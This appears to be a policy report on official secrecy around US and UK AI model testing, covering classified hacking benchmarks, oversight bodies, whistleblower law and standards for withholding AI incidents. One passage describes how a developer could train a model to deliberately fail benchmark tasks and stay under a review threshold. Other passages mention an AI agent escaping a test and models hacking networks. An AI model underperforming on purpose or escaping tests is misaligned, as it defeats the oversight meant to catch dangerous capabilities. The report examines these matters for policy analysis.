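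The government has better reasons for withholding the partners' names. It said the names came from developers' confidential customer lists, and a list of an unreleased model's users would help a spy who wanted the model. But the index dates the emails from 25 June to 17 September, which shows that officials were telling developers which customers could have early access more than a month before the framework was finished.

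Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, pointed to the administration's record of playing companies off against each other and punishing those that resist it. Because the criteria are secret, a company that missed out cannot find out why, though the secrecy does not prove that officials favoured anyone. In early December the framework was still unpublished, and no court ruling on the exemptions had been reported.

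### Who the testers answer to

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration also planned to move three senior officials to the White House from the centre that tests models, by then called CAISSI. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A Commerce Department official said that the commerce secretary had invited both men six months earlier to co-manage the centre.

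On 8 November the Associated Press reported that staff at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relied on two former officials who asked for anonymity to protect current employees. Some critics feared political appointees would soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money.

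If the accounts are right, Cairncross helped to stop the centre's reports and now helps to run it. But the centre had other reasons to publish less. Its director left in April after only days in the job, his successor resigned in July, and the head of NIST, its parent institute, has been standing in since. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

The evidence for these secrets is uneven, and people who discuss them often confuse what the government has classified, what it has simply not released, and what only anonymous officials have described.

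| Information | Status in early December 2026 | Basis for what the public knows |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking benchmark and threshold for covered models | Classified | Executive Order 14409 |
| Voluntary framework | Withheld since August; officials cited classification in October | Axios' White House source, then the government's letter |
| Names of trusted partners | Withheld on security and business grounds | The government's letter |
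| Terms for joining GOLD EAGLE | Unpublished | Press release that omitted them |
| Page on testing agreements | Removed without explanation | Reuters' check of the website |
| CAISI's model evaluations | Mostly unpublished since June | Unnamed sources for the instruction; visible lack of reports |
| White House supervision of testers | Not officially confirmed | Unnamed current and former officials |

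### The Mythos tests on classified systems

Part of one set of results became public. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in only hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. Twelve days later a US official, whom the Associated Press did not name, said that the model had found vulnerabilities in classified systems. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

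The two accounts describe very different events. A model can find a flaw by reading a program's code and still be unable to use it. To break in, it has to write a working exploit, reach the system and get past any other defences. Classified networks are normally separate from the public internet, so they are hard for an outsider to reach.

Nobody without a security clearance can tell which account is closer to the truth. The answer depends on which systems the testers chose, whether they gave the model the source code or a user's account, and whether anyone was defending the network. A result that sounds terrifying could mean that a model with privileged access found old flaws in neglected software. It could also mean that an adversary with a similar model would be able to read the government's secrets, which would call for a much more urgent response.

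Partial secrecy gave the public the most dramatic sentence about the tests without the conditions behind it, and officials were unwilling to confirm or correct it. Full secrecy would have told people nothing about the tests, while a short official summary would have told them roughly how worried to be. Warner spoke the day before the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its export-control letter. Nobody has shown a connection, but people wondering whether the letter was reasonable had little else to go on. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Neither they nor the government's supporters could use the government's own tests to check or rebut that judgement.

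Without naming any system, an official summary could have reported how many systems were tested, what access the model started with, how many intrusions it completed and whether agencies had fixed the flaws. The last item might have had to wait, because disclosing that flaws remained open would invite attacks.

### What the case for secrecy covers

There are good reasons to keep the test tasks secret. If a developer knows the questions, it can train its model on them, and the score then measures preparation instead of ability. In this case a developer might want a low score rather than a high one, because a model below the threshold avoids the government's review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 60% on 200 tasks. A developer that knew both the tasks and the threshold could train its model to refuse or fail a few tasks and score 58%, although the model would be just as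 dangerous on other networks. Keeping both secret makes this much harder.

Detailed results can also guide attackers. A report might show which model is best at attacking hospital equipment, or which defence is least likely to stop it. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, accepted much of this in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and agreed that adversaries might steal technology or sabotage American systems, but he asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". His main reason was that CAISI's reports on security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

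Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, made a similar argument for different reasons. The administration's AI Action Plan had told CAISI to publish evaluations, where appropriate, of whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party propaganda. He wrote that CAISI's latest evaluations left this out. There is little reason to keep propaganda tests secret, since a foreign government learns nothing useful from hearing that its model censors answers.

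Other critics focused on the framework. In a statement included in Rocco's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compared it to banking. He argued that outside auditors and customers need to know what standards a bank has to meet. The comparison also shows where secrecy can be reasonable. American bank regulators publish their rules but keep individual banks' ratings confidential, partly because a bad rating could start a run. The White House has kept both the rules and the results from the public.

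Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected that outsiders could not judge the quality of the benchmarks or see who was shaping the framework. The government cannot fully meet her first objection while keeping the tasks secret, because nobody can fully assess a test without reading it. Independent experts with clearances could review the tasks and publish a general verdict, which would meet much of her concern. Disclosing who shaped the framework does not carry the risks of publishing the tasks, because a list of the companies that commented on a draft would not help anyone cheat on a test or attack a network.

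The arguments for secrecy therefore apply to the tasks, the threshold, and some of the results, but not to how long a review takes, who makes the decision, what a trusted partner must do to qualify, or how a company can challenge a refusal. The government may have a reason to hide these details of the review process too, but it has not given one.

### What Britain published

Britain's AI Security Institute faces the same risks but publishes much more than the US government. On 1 December 2026 it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that these two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks cost a median of $168 each. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating of both models' hacking ability.

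The institute also gave the conditions that were missing from the Mythos story. It had hardened the network and left no deliberate way in. But the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models more starting access than intended. From these facts, readers can see that the result is serious and why a real, defended company might be harder to break into, but attackers can't learn how the models got in.

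The comparison does not prove that the US could safely publish everything. The British network was a simulation, so describing a successful attack on it exposed no real organisations, whereas publishing results from classified American systems would expose real ones. The institute was also reporting on models OpenAI had already released, while the American framework deals mostly with models the public cannot yet use. Announcing that an unreleased model is unusually good at hacking could tell thieves which developer to target.

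That last problem goes away once a model is on sale. In late 2024, when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart published joint tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI within weeks of their release. Withholding results for released models needs another reason, such as an unpatched flaw found in testing. The White House has not said publicly whether CAISI will resume such reports, or what would have to happen first.

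## Who checks official secrecy, and how is it abused?

The White House has refused to publish its framework for testing AI models, so outsiders cannot judge its reasons. Some people, including legislators, inspectors general and judges, are allowed to read such documents and object to the secrecy. Reporters and whistleblowers can act when those people do not. Each of these groups sees only part of what a government hides, and several learn of a secret only if the agency keeping it tells them.

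### Legislators who know but cannot tell

American law requires the president to keep the intelligence committees of Congress informed about intelligence activities. For the most sensitive ones, presidents have briefed only a handful of congressional leaders. In July 2003 the Bush administration told Senator Jay Rockefeller about a warrantless wiretapping programme. He wrote to the vice-president that he could not properly evaluate it because the rules stopped him from consulting his staff or a lawyer. The New York Times revealed the programme to the public more than two years later.

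The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in a debate or hearing, but a member who reveals secrets can lose access to classified information. From 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned, without giving details, that the government had secretly reinterpreted a surveillance law in a way that would anger Americans. Few people understood the warning until Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents in 2013.

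An FBI investigation into foreign spies who stole a model's weights would probably count as an intelligence activity, but an AI agent's escape from a test might not. Agencies also refuse requests from members of Congress who are cleared to see the information. The Washington Examiner's *Overclassification reform advocates see opportunity in Biden and Trump sagas* reported that members of both parties on the Senate Intelligence Committee criticised Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, for declining to share details of the classified papers found with Biden and Trump.

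Congress has more power once a matter is public, because a committee cannot hold hearings or issue subpoenas about an incident it has never heard of. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that members of both parties questioned the head of Nvidia in early December over chips diverted to China. Subpoenas for the company's board looked likely, and Democrats were expected to hold more hearings after taking control of Congress in January.

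Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee can read secret material, but ministers may withhold some of it and the prime minister can cut passages from its reports. In the Afghan case, ministers told neither the committee nor the auditors.

### Inspectors general and judges

Most large American agencies have an inspector general, who can read classified files and question staff. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. Judges on the secret surveillance court had approved all four applications after hearing only the government's side.

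Presidents can dismiss inspectors general, and Trump fired about 17 in January 2025. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress notice, but did not reinstate them. The heads of some departments can also stop an inspector general's investigation on national security grounds, though they must tell Congress. Inspectors general examine officials, not private companies, so the one at the Commerce Department could ask why the government told CAISI to stop publishing, but not why a developer kept quiet about a theft.

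Judges can read secret evidence and overrule the government, but only if someone brings a case. British courts use special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who argue against the government in closed hearings. After reading the secret material, they normally cannot discuss it with the people whose interests they represent, so they cannot ask them whether it is true. Since 2015 the American surveillance court has been able to appoint cleared lawyers to argue the other side, mostly on new legal questions. In the B-29 case, the US Supreme Court allowed judges to accept some claims of secrecy without reading the documents.

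American judges are especially reluctant to rule on who may see secrets. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court wrote that the president's power to control classified information comes mainly from the Constitution and doesn't depend on Congress. The Congressional Research Service (2017) notes that such statements in the Court's rulings were not binding, although some lawyers read them as making the power almost unlimited. An AI company that lost its clearances would therefore struggle to get a judge to examine the reason.

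### The office that inspects classification

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, can investigate complaints about classification from inside or outside the government. Its director can order an agency to declassify information, though the agency can appeal to the president.

The Information Security Oversight Office is small. It inspected five agencies in fiscal year 2024, according to its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). It also reviewed nine guides that tell staff at the Commerce and State departments and a Pentagon research agency what to mark as secret, and found faults in eight. Of 161 classified documents it checked, 34% contained errors. The most common error was a missing list of sources, so the error rate is stronger evidence of careless paperwork than of unjustified secrecy.

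An appeals panel of officials from several agencies can overrule the agency that classified a document. Blanton and Harper (2023) of the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, told a Senate committee that the panel had ruled for openness more than 75% of the time since 1996. But it had 1,317 cases waiting. Although ISOO has since changed the procedures, an appeal that takes years would be useless for news of an AI incident.

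The Public Interest Declassification Board can only advise. In its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), it complained that a summary of presidential intelligence briefings and 17 interview transcripts were still secret more than two decades after the September 11 attacks. The commission that investigated the attacks had wanted them released.

### Hiding mistakes and embarrassment

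Section 1.7 of Executive Order 13526, which the White House issued in 2009, forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to "prevent embarrassment to a person, organization, or agency". It also forbids them from classifying information to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that does not need protection.

Officials misused secrecy long before the order existed. Goitein (2023), of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, described a 1947 memo about radiation experiments on people, in which the Atomic Energy Commission told staff to classify documents that "might have [an] adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". In the 1960s the FBI marked its wiretapping of Martin Luther King as top secret, although the wiretaps were meant to discredit him. More recently, in 2019, a White House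 lawyer moved the record of Trump's call with Ukraine's president to a highly classified server after an aide raised concerns about the call.

The rule is hard to enforce because it depends on motive. A report on how intruders stole a model from a government testing centre might both contain a real secret and embarrass the centre's managers. Courts usually accept the classification if releasing the information would do real harm, even if the classification also hides something else. Authorised holders of the information can challenge its classification, and the order forbids retaliation, but the public and most AI company staff never see the information.

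In theory, officials who classify information improperly can be punished. In 2010 prosecutors charged Thomas Drake, an NSA official who had complained about waste and illegal surveillance, with keeping secret documents at home. One was an email congratulating staff, titled "What a Success". Prosecutors dropped the main charges in 2011. J. William Leonard, a former head of ISOO who had advised Drake's defence, then asked the government to discipline whoever had classified the email, but nobody was punished. Goitein told the Senate that no official had ever faced serious consequences for classifying too much, while those who disclose secrets face harsh penalties.

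### How much is overclassified?

Officials can overclassify without any bad motive, because a cautious one has little reason to leave a document unclassified. Goitein's examples of overclassified documents include a Navy report on shark attacks and a diplomat's description of a wedding in Dagestan.

Nobody knows how much information is overclassified. A Reagan administration official thought only 10% of classification protected legitimate secrets, while a Pentagon official under George W. Bush put overclassification at 50%. Senator Gary Peters, who chaired the hearing at which Goitein spoke, cited experts who believed that 50% to 90% of classified material could safely be public (Peters, 2023). He also put the system's cost at more than $18 billion a year. These percentages are guesses by people who knew the system well. The appeals panel's 75% comes from actual decisions, but people usually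 appeal when they expect to win, and the figure includes documents released only in part. It therefore probably overstates the share of all secrets that agencies could publish.

There is no current count of the documents either. ISOO stopped publishing totals because agencies' data were so poor. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published in September 2026, gives the latest government-wide figures, from the 2017 fiscal year. Officials made 58,501 original classification decisions that year. Staff made 49 million derivative decisions, about 840 for each original one, which copy an existing marking onto a new document that uses the same information.

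The government's hacking benchmark is classified, and under derivative marking, a tester who quotes a secret part of it must mark that part of the report as secret too. One classification decision made in 2026 could therefore make years of results secret. The executive order tells staff to put secret details in a separate annex where practicable, so that the rest can circulate, but agencies that want to be careful, or to avoid publishing, can easily ignore this.

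### Selective disclosure and endless renewal

Officials who control a secret can also release only the parts that help them. In 2003, with President Bush's approval, the vice-president's chief of staff gave a reporter selected parts of a secret intelligence assessment of Iraq's weapons. Those parts supported the case for the war, but the public could not see the doubts elsewhere in the document.

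The president can authorise an official to declassify whatever they choose. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants*, reported in July that Trump had given this freedom to Bill Pulte, then the acting director of national intelligence. A former official warned that careless releases could ruin the tools that American hackers rely on, damage relations with allies or get people killed. An administration could also release a disfavoured developer's worst test results and keep its rivals' results secret, which would mislead readers about which company's models were more dangerous even though the published results were accurate.

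The practice of repeatedly extending secrecy is easier to document. The executive order says that no information may stay classified indefinitely, but agencies can seek exemptions from its 25-year limit. Blanton and Harper found that the Pentagon was still withholding 60-year-old documents about the American missiles in Italy and Turkey during the Cuban missile crisis. The agency that classified a document usually also decides whether to keep it secret, and it would have to admit a mistake to release it.

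### Secrecy against a disfavoured company

Governments can use access to secrets as a reward or punishment. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA who had contradicted Trump's claims about the 2020 election. The order also suspended clearances held by staff at Krebs's employer, the security company SentinelOne. Without clearances, a company can lose government work and its staff cannot read secret warnings about threats.

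In the clearest AI dispute, a judge found that the Defense Department abused its power by labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk. The evidence about the later export controls is less clear. The Brennan Center wrote that the Commerce Department apparently acted after another company told it about a loophole in the models' safeguards. Some people suspected the Pentagon dispute had played a part, it added, which the administration's allies denied. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described the decision as the result of a struggle for influence among people close to the president. CAISI had apparently tested the model days earlier, but its findings seem to have made little difference.

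None of this proves that the order was a punishment. The controls ended after 18 days, and the government may have had evidence it could not publish. But when a government acts against a company on secret evidence, perhaps after a tip from another company, the targeted company cannot show that the real purpose was to hurt it. If officials had classified the tip to protect a competitor, they would have broken section 1.7, and very few people would have been able to notice.

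### Reporters and their sources

Reporters revealed much of what the public knows about American AI secrecy in 2026, including the instruction to CAISI. They do not need an agency's permission to investigate, and American judges almost never stop them from publishing. But they depend on sources who know a secret and are willing to risk revealing it.

That risk has grown. In April 2025 the Justice Department withdrew a policy that had mostly stopped prosecutors from seeking reporters' records in leak investigations. In January 2026 FBI agents investigating a government contractor searched a Washington Post reporter's home. A source who reads about such a search may decide to stay quiet, even if the reporter did nothing illegal.

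### Legal protection for AI staff

When a government hides an AI incident, the AI company's staff may be the only people outside government who know about it. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recount that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. They also cite a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections, but she disputes this. Outsiders, and even courts, would find it very hard to tell the real reason.

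California's SB 53 bans retaliation against employees whose job is to assess, manage or respond to the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed which employees qualify for protection.

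Suppose a safety engineer learns that her managers are hiding the theft of a model that is good at hacking. SB 53 probably does not require the company to report a theft that has hurt nobody, so its silence may not break the law. For SB 53 to protect her, she would have to argue that the theft creates a catastrophic risk, which is plausible but uncertain. A contractor, or an engineer who designs the company's app, could know the same facts and have no protection under SB 53. A broader California law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the government, but it may not cover her if the silence is legal. Neither law gives her a right to go to a newspaper.

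The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would lower the threshold by protecting AI staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. It would also cover reports of security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, which fits the engineer's case well. The bill went to the Senate's health and labour committee on 15 May 2025, and Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a page that tracks it, lists no action since. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reported that 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman in support.

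In June 2026 Grassley and a Democratic colleague offered a nearly identical text, which also covered contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress had not finished that bill by early December. A separate Senate bill on whistleblowers who work for government contractors was on the House's list for 30 November, according to Newsroom America.

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill gives staff a right to reveal classified information. Someone who learned a secret through government work has to use official channels. Employees and contractors of intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a credible complaint about Trump's call to Ukraine. The committees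 learned of the complaint from the inspector general, Michael Atkinson, whom Trump fired the following April. Federal law forbids employers to punish intelligence contractors for using these channels, but contractors who are punished must rely on officials, not a court, to enforce the ban.

### Britain's missing defence

In some ways, staff at private AI companies are better protected in Britain. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects most workers, including many contractors, when they report a danger to anyone's health or safety, a crime, or a cover-up of either. They can report to their employer or a designated regulator, and in limited circumstances to the press. The Act does not protect disclosures that are themselves crimes, such as those that break the Official Secrets Act.

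Nobody charged under the Official Secrets Act 1989 can argue in their defence that the disclosure served the public interest. David Shayler, a former MI5 officer, gave documents to the Mail on Sunday in 1997, alleging incompetence and wrongdoing. In *R v Shayler* (2002) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the Act left no room for such a defence and that this did not violate Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges reasoned that the ban was not absolute because Shayler could have taken his concerns to ministers, police or senior officials, or asked for permission to publish and challenged a refusal in court. A jury convicted him that November, and he received a six-month sentence.

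The argument relies on those channels working. A tester at the UK AI Security Institute who believes ministers are hiding a dangerous result could ask them for permission to publish it. If they refused, a judge could review the decision but would normally give great weight to the government's view of the danger.

In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises on reforming English law, recommended a public interest defence for anyone charged under the 1989 Act, including journalists. Defendants would have to prove that both the disclosure and the way they made it were in the public interest. The commission also wanted an independent commissioner to investigate officials' concerns, as an alternative to leaking. But it proposed tougher measures too, including longer maximum sentences and no longer requiring prosecutors to prove damage in many cases against officials.

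The Home Office opposed a public interest defence in a 2021 consultation, arguing that it would undermine efforts to prevent damaging disclosures. Parliament replaced the older espionage laws with the National Security Act 2023 but did not add the defence to the Official Secrets Act 1989.

### The officials' reply

Officials answer that each person who learns a secret may leak it. In June 2002 the NSA's director briefed the intelligence committees behind closed doors about messages intercepted the day before the September 11 attacks. Television news reported the messages' contents the same day.

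Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of revealing it within a year. If 50 people know, the chance of a leak is about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Briefing 15 legislators raises it to 48%, a significant increase. If a thousand people at the agencies and the company already know, the secret will almost certainly get out anyway, so the briefing makes practically no difference. The officials' argument is therefore strongest for a small, recent secret, such as which server investigators are watching, and weakest for a large testing programme.

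Officials also say that some checks work out of public view. Before the government argued the Pentagon Papers case, its lawyer, Solicitor General Erwin Griswold, read the items that agencies wanted to protect and decided that disclosing most of them posed no serious threat. Goitein reports that, because Griswold objected, the government defended the secrecy of only a fraction of the items in court. The public did not know this at the time. Officials may also take more care over a decision if they expect an inspector to read it.

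But outsiders cannot tell whether a check is working quietly or doing nothing. Publishing how often inspectors or judges overruled an agency would help without revealing the secrets themselves.

### If an AI incident were hidden today

Officials might ask a developer to say nothing about the theft of a model that is good at hacking, and the company might agree without anyone seeking a court order.

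| Check | Washington | London |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators | Intelligence committees, if agencies brief them | Intelligence and Security Committee, if ministers or agencies tell it |
| Auditors and inspectors general | Could investigate officials after a complaint | National Audit Office, if the response costs public money |
| Judges | Nothing to rule on | Nothing to rule on |
| Classification inspectors | Only if officials classified something | No direct equivalent |
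| Company staff | Some California safety staff have protection | Most workers have some protection |
| Press | Can publish if someone talks | Can publish if someone talks, unless a judge forbids it |

Governments can avoid more of these checks by quietly asking a company to stay silent than by issuing a formal order. Classifying a report creates a record of the official responsible, the reason and the end date, and an injunction has to go before a judge. A phone call to a company's chief executive may leave no record for an inspector to find. Staff who carry out the request, or outside researchers who find traces of a stolen model, would then be the most likely to reveal the secret.

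If US officials instead classified a dangerous result from the government's own tests, there would be more formal checks, because ISOO and the appeals panel could review the decision, though probably too slowly. In the UK, the AI Security Institute can publish test results and often does, but its staff could face prosecution for releasing a damaging one without permission.

Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act, a bill before Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see an incident without waiting for the company to report it. The evaluators would still work for the government and have to obey its secrecy rules. Most of the bill's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

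## How should a government decide, case by case?

An official can keep an AI incident quiet with a phone call that leaves no record, so a lot depends on the standard the official applies first. Lawyers and political theorists have proposed several standards, mostly with wars, spies and surveillance in mind, and these need some adapting to apply to a stolen AI model.

### What people want to keep secret

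The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, a longstanding critic of government secrecy, calls for much stricter secrecy around AI in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025). He compares the leading AI laboratories to private nuclear facilities and argues that publishing safety information cannot protect them from foreign spies. He would leave low-risk models almost unregulated. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to be open about their safety tests, while the state enforced secrecy over the models' weights and new algorithms. High-risk models and the methods for building them would become state secrets, and people working on them would need security clearances.

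He was trying to prevent thefts and did not discuss how to handle news of one, but his system would affect that news too. An engineer who explained how an agent escaped from a test would often have to describe how the developer had built it, which could be a state secret under his rules. The government would gain a power it lacks under current American law over what a private company says about its own failures.

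Others want outsiders to examine incidents publicly. Hugging Face's chief executive has gone furthest by proposing that companies publish full records of what their agents did. Mackenzie Arnold listed what outsiders still needed to know about the July breach, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, whether the instructions had pushed the agents towards cheating, and whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before, which it had.

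Arnold and Llerena also want confidential reports, after which officials could warn the public and vulnerable companies where appropriate.

None of these writers wants to publish the weights of a dangerous model or hide an attack from its victim. They disagree mainly about whether to announce a theft or a model's dangerous ability, and how long officials may withhold a full account of a failure from the public.

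### The Tshwane Principles

The most detailed standard for official secrecy is the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information* (2013), usually called the Tshwane Principles. Twenty-two organisations and academic centres wrote them after consulting more than 500 experts from over 70 countries. The principles draw on international law and court rulings but do not bind any government.

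Under the Principles, a government that wants to keep a secret must prove that disclosure poses a real and identifiable risk of significant harm to national security, that this risk outweighs the public interest in disclosure, and that no milder measure would prevent the harm. This resembles the proportionality test that European judges use. The Principles also require officials to give specific reasons, and a minister's certificate is never conclusive. Avoiding embarrassment or a loss of public confidence does not justify secrecy.

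Officials must also consider whether they could reduce the harm from disclosure another way, including by spending a reasonable amount of money. In an AI case, for example, if a government could pay programmers to repair volunteer-maintained software within two weeks, it would have a poor case for keeping a flaw in that software secret for two months.

The Tshwane Principles list subjects that may be secret, including defence plans, weapons, protective measures for critical infrastructure, and intelligence sources and methods. They also list subjects that should almost always be public. Under the principles, officials may never cite national security to withhold information about gross human rights violations. The principles also set a strong presumption in favour of disclosing abuses of power and anything that would help people understand or reduce an imminent threat to public safety, even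 if a private company caused it. Officials may withhold information in these last two categories only in the most exceptional circumstances, for a strictly limited time, and only if they have no reasonable way to limit the harm from publishing it.

A theft of model weights involves both information that governments may withhold under the Tshwane Principles and information that they should normally disclose. How investigators traced the thief is an intelligence method, while the existence of a stolen hacking model is a threat that people could prepare for. Officials are supposed to weigh the two, but the principles don't specify how much weight to give each.

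The Principles also fit private companies awkwardly, because they mainly cover information that public authorities hold. The right to know does extend to information that authorities are legally entitled to obtain, so a broad reporting law would make it cover many more AI incidents. The drafters also rejected every order that forbids publication on national security grounds. That rule rightly protects a newspaper that has an embarrassing memo, but it would also protect someone about to post working instructions for making a lethal virus.

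### Secrets that people know about

Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard, argued in a 1999 essay that some policies citizens would support can work only if officials hide part of them, as with unmarked police cars. According to Mokrosinska (2018), in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, Thompson's argument requires that the secrecy be necessary and that the public know officials are keeping a secret.

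Thompson and Amy Gutmann had earlier argued, more practically, that officials may hide the details of a policy but not the policy itself, and that citizens must be able to judge the policy in advance and review the details afterwards. A government could meet this standard by announcing that it will sometimes ask AI developers to delay news of a theft by up to 60 days, without saying when it has done so.

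Rahul Sagar objected in his 2007 article *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* that even discussing the reasons for a secret can give it away. This risk is greater when such secrets are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the government states every three months whether any request for silence about an AI theft is in force. A foreign spy agency that has stolen a model thinks there is a 5% chance that someone has noticed. If requests about other thefts are in force only 10% of the time, an announcement that a request is in force raises the agency's estimate to about 34% (0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10)), and it would probably move the stolen copy. If requests about other thefts are in force 90% of the time, the same announcement raises the estimate only to about 5.5%.

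AI thefts that officials want to keep secret are probably rare, so announcing a secrecy request when it is made could tip off the spies responsible. The government could instead publish its policy in advance and the number of requests a year late, which would reveal much less to them.

David Pozen's *Deep Secrecy* (2010) turns the distinction into a scale. A secret is *deep* if a small group of similar officials hides its existence. It is *shallow* if ordinary citizens know that officials are withholding something and can roughly guess what. The White House's framework for testing AI models is a shallow secret, and Protect Democracy could sue for it only because its existence was public.

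Pozen measured a secret's depth by how many people know of it, what kinds of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. The kinds of people can matter more than the number. In his example, the CIA is secretly planning to assassinate a foreign leader. Telling more CIA officers probably would not change what happens, but telling a few Justice Department lawyers could, because their job is to enforce the law. Similarly, officials hiding a theft of model weights would learn more by telling one bank regulator than by telling ten more spies.

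Pozen argued that deep secrets usually do more harm than shallow ones. Outsiders cannot offer advice about something they have never heard of, and staff who object can turn only to the press. For example, Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, telephoned the New York Times about the Bush administration's warrantless wiretapping. If officials cannot tell the public in advance, Pozen wants them to tell Congress. If they cannot do that, they should tell other agencies, or at least more people in their own agency.

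Pozen accepted that some deep secrets are useful. He imagined health officials who discover a new virus and say nothing for a while because they do not yet know how it spreads. Such secrecy is less objectionable in a crisis if the officials have clear legal authority and a narrow, uncontroversial aim, and if they explain themselves as soon and as fully as they can. But he noted that this reasoning assumes the officials are the right people to choose between preventing a panic and letting people take precautions.

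His scale has two weaknesses. First, the depth of a secret depends on how someone describes it. The public knows that the US government tests AI models in secret, so "a test result" describes a shallow secret. But if the result is that a model can take over a power grid, hardly anyone could have guessed it. Second, a shallow secret can still be bad. The law professor Jenny-Brooke Condon has drawn attention to those that conceal illegal government conduct. For example, citizens may know that a surveillance programme exists without knowing that it breaks the law.

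### Can anyone be trusted to check?

Sagar doubts that anyone can apply these tests reliably. Only the executive can calculate the harm from disclosure, and Sagar compares relying on its calculation to asking a suspect to provide the evidence. Legislators depend on what the executive shows them. After the wiretapping story broke, Senator Ron Wyden joked, "What do I know? I'm only on the Intelligence Committee." Judges usually defer to executive officials.

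Better access would not fully solve this. Members of the committee that reviews secrets may help hide mistakes if the president's party controls it, or release secrets for political advantage if the other party does. Voters cannot tell whether either has happened. A later investigation can be public, but the damage may already be done, and officials may have destroyed the files.

Sagar concluded that democracies in practice depend on leaks, which made him uneasy because the public must then rely on private newspapers and the leaker's personal virtue. In a 2013 book he set conditions for a justified leak. The leaker should have clear and convincing evidence of an abuse of power, disclose no more than necessary, avoid disproportionate harm to public safety and be willing to give their name.

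He was probably too pessimistic about some of the checks. One of his examples was the total budget of the American intelligence agencies. A former CIA director had told Congress that releasing even one figure would soon lead to a description of the agencies' activities. The government began publishing the total in October 2007 and has published it every year since, while still withholding most of the details. Outside reviewers also sometimes win. Serbia's information commissioner ordered the country's intelligence agency to tell a campaign group how many people it had put under electronic surveillance, but could not force the agency to comply. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Serbia, treating the agency's refusal as a breach of the right to receive information.

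Outsiders can also check AI incidents in ways that were not possible in Sagar's examples. They can test a released model, and the owner of a hacked server has its logs. Neither check helps with a theft of weights, which may leave traces only inside the company. An engineer who wants to reveal such a theft will know what the model can do but may not know that investigators are watching the thief, so even an honest leaker could misjudge the harm of disclosure.

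### Five cases where the answer is clearer

*Weights that someone has already posted online.* Under the Tshwane Principles, an attempt to stop further publication of widely available information is presumptively invalid, and it fails Thompson's condition of necessity for the same reason. The Principles treat information as widely available once no practical measure could keep it secret. Removing the file may still help in the first hour after an upload, when three people have downloaded it, but not after a thousand downloads. Officials could reasonably ask the host to remove the file quickly and avoid publicizing its address, but they should announce the leak at once and keep secret only how the thief got in, until the developer has fixed the vulnerability.

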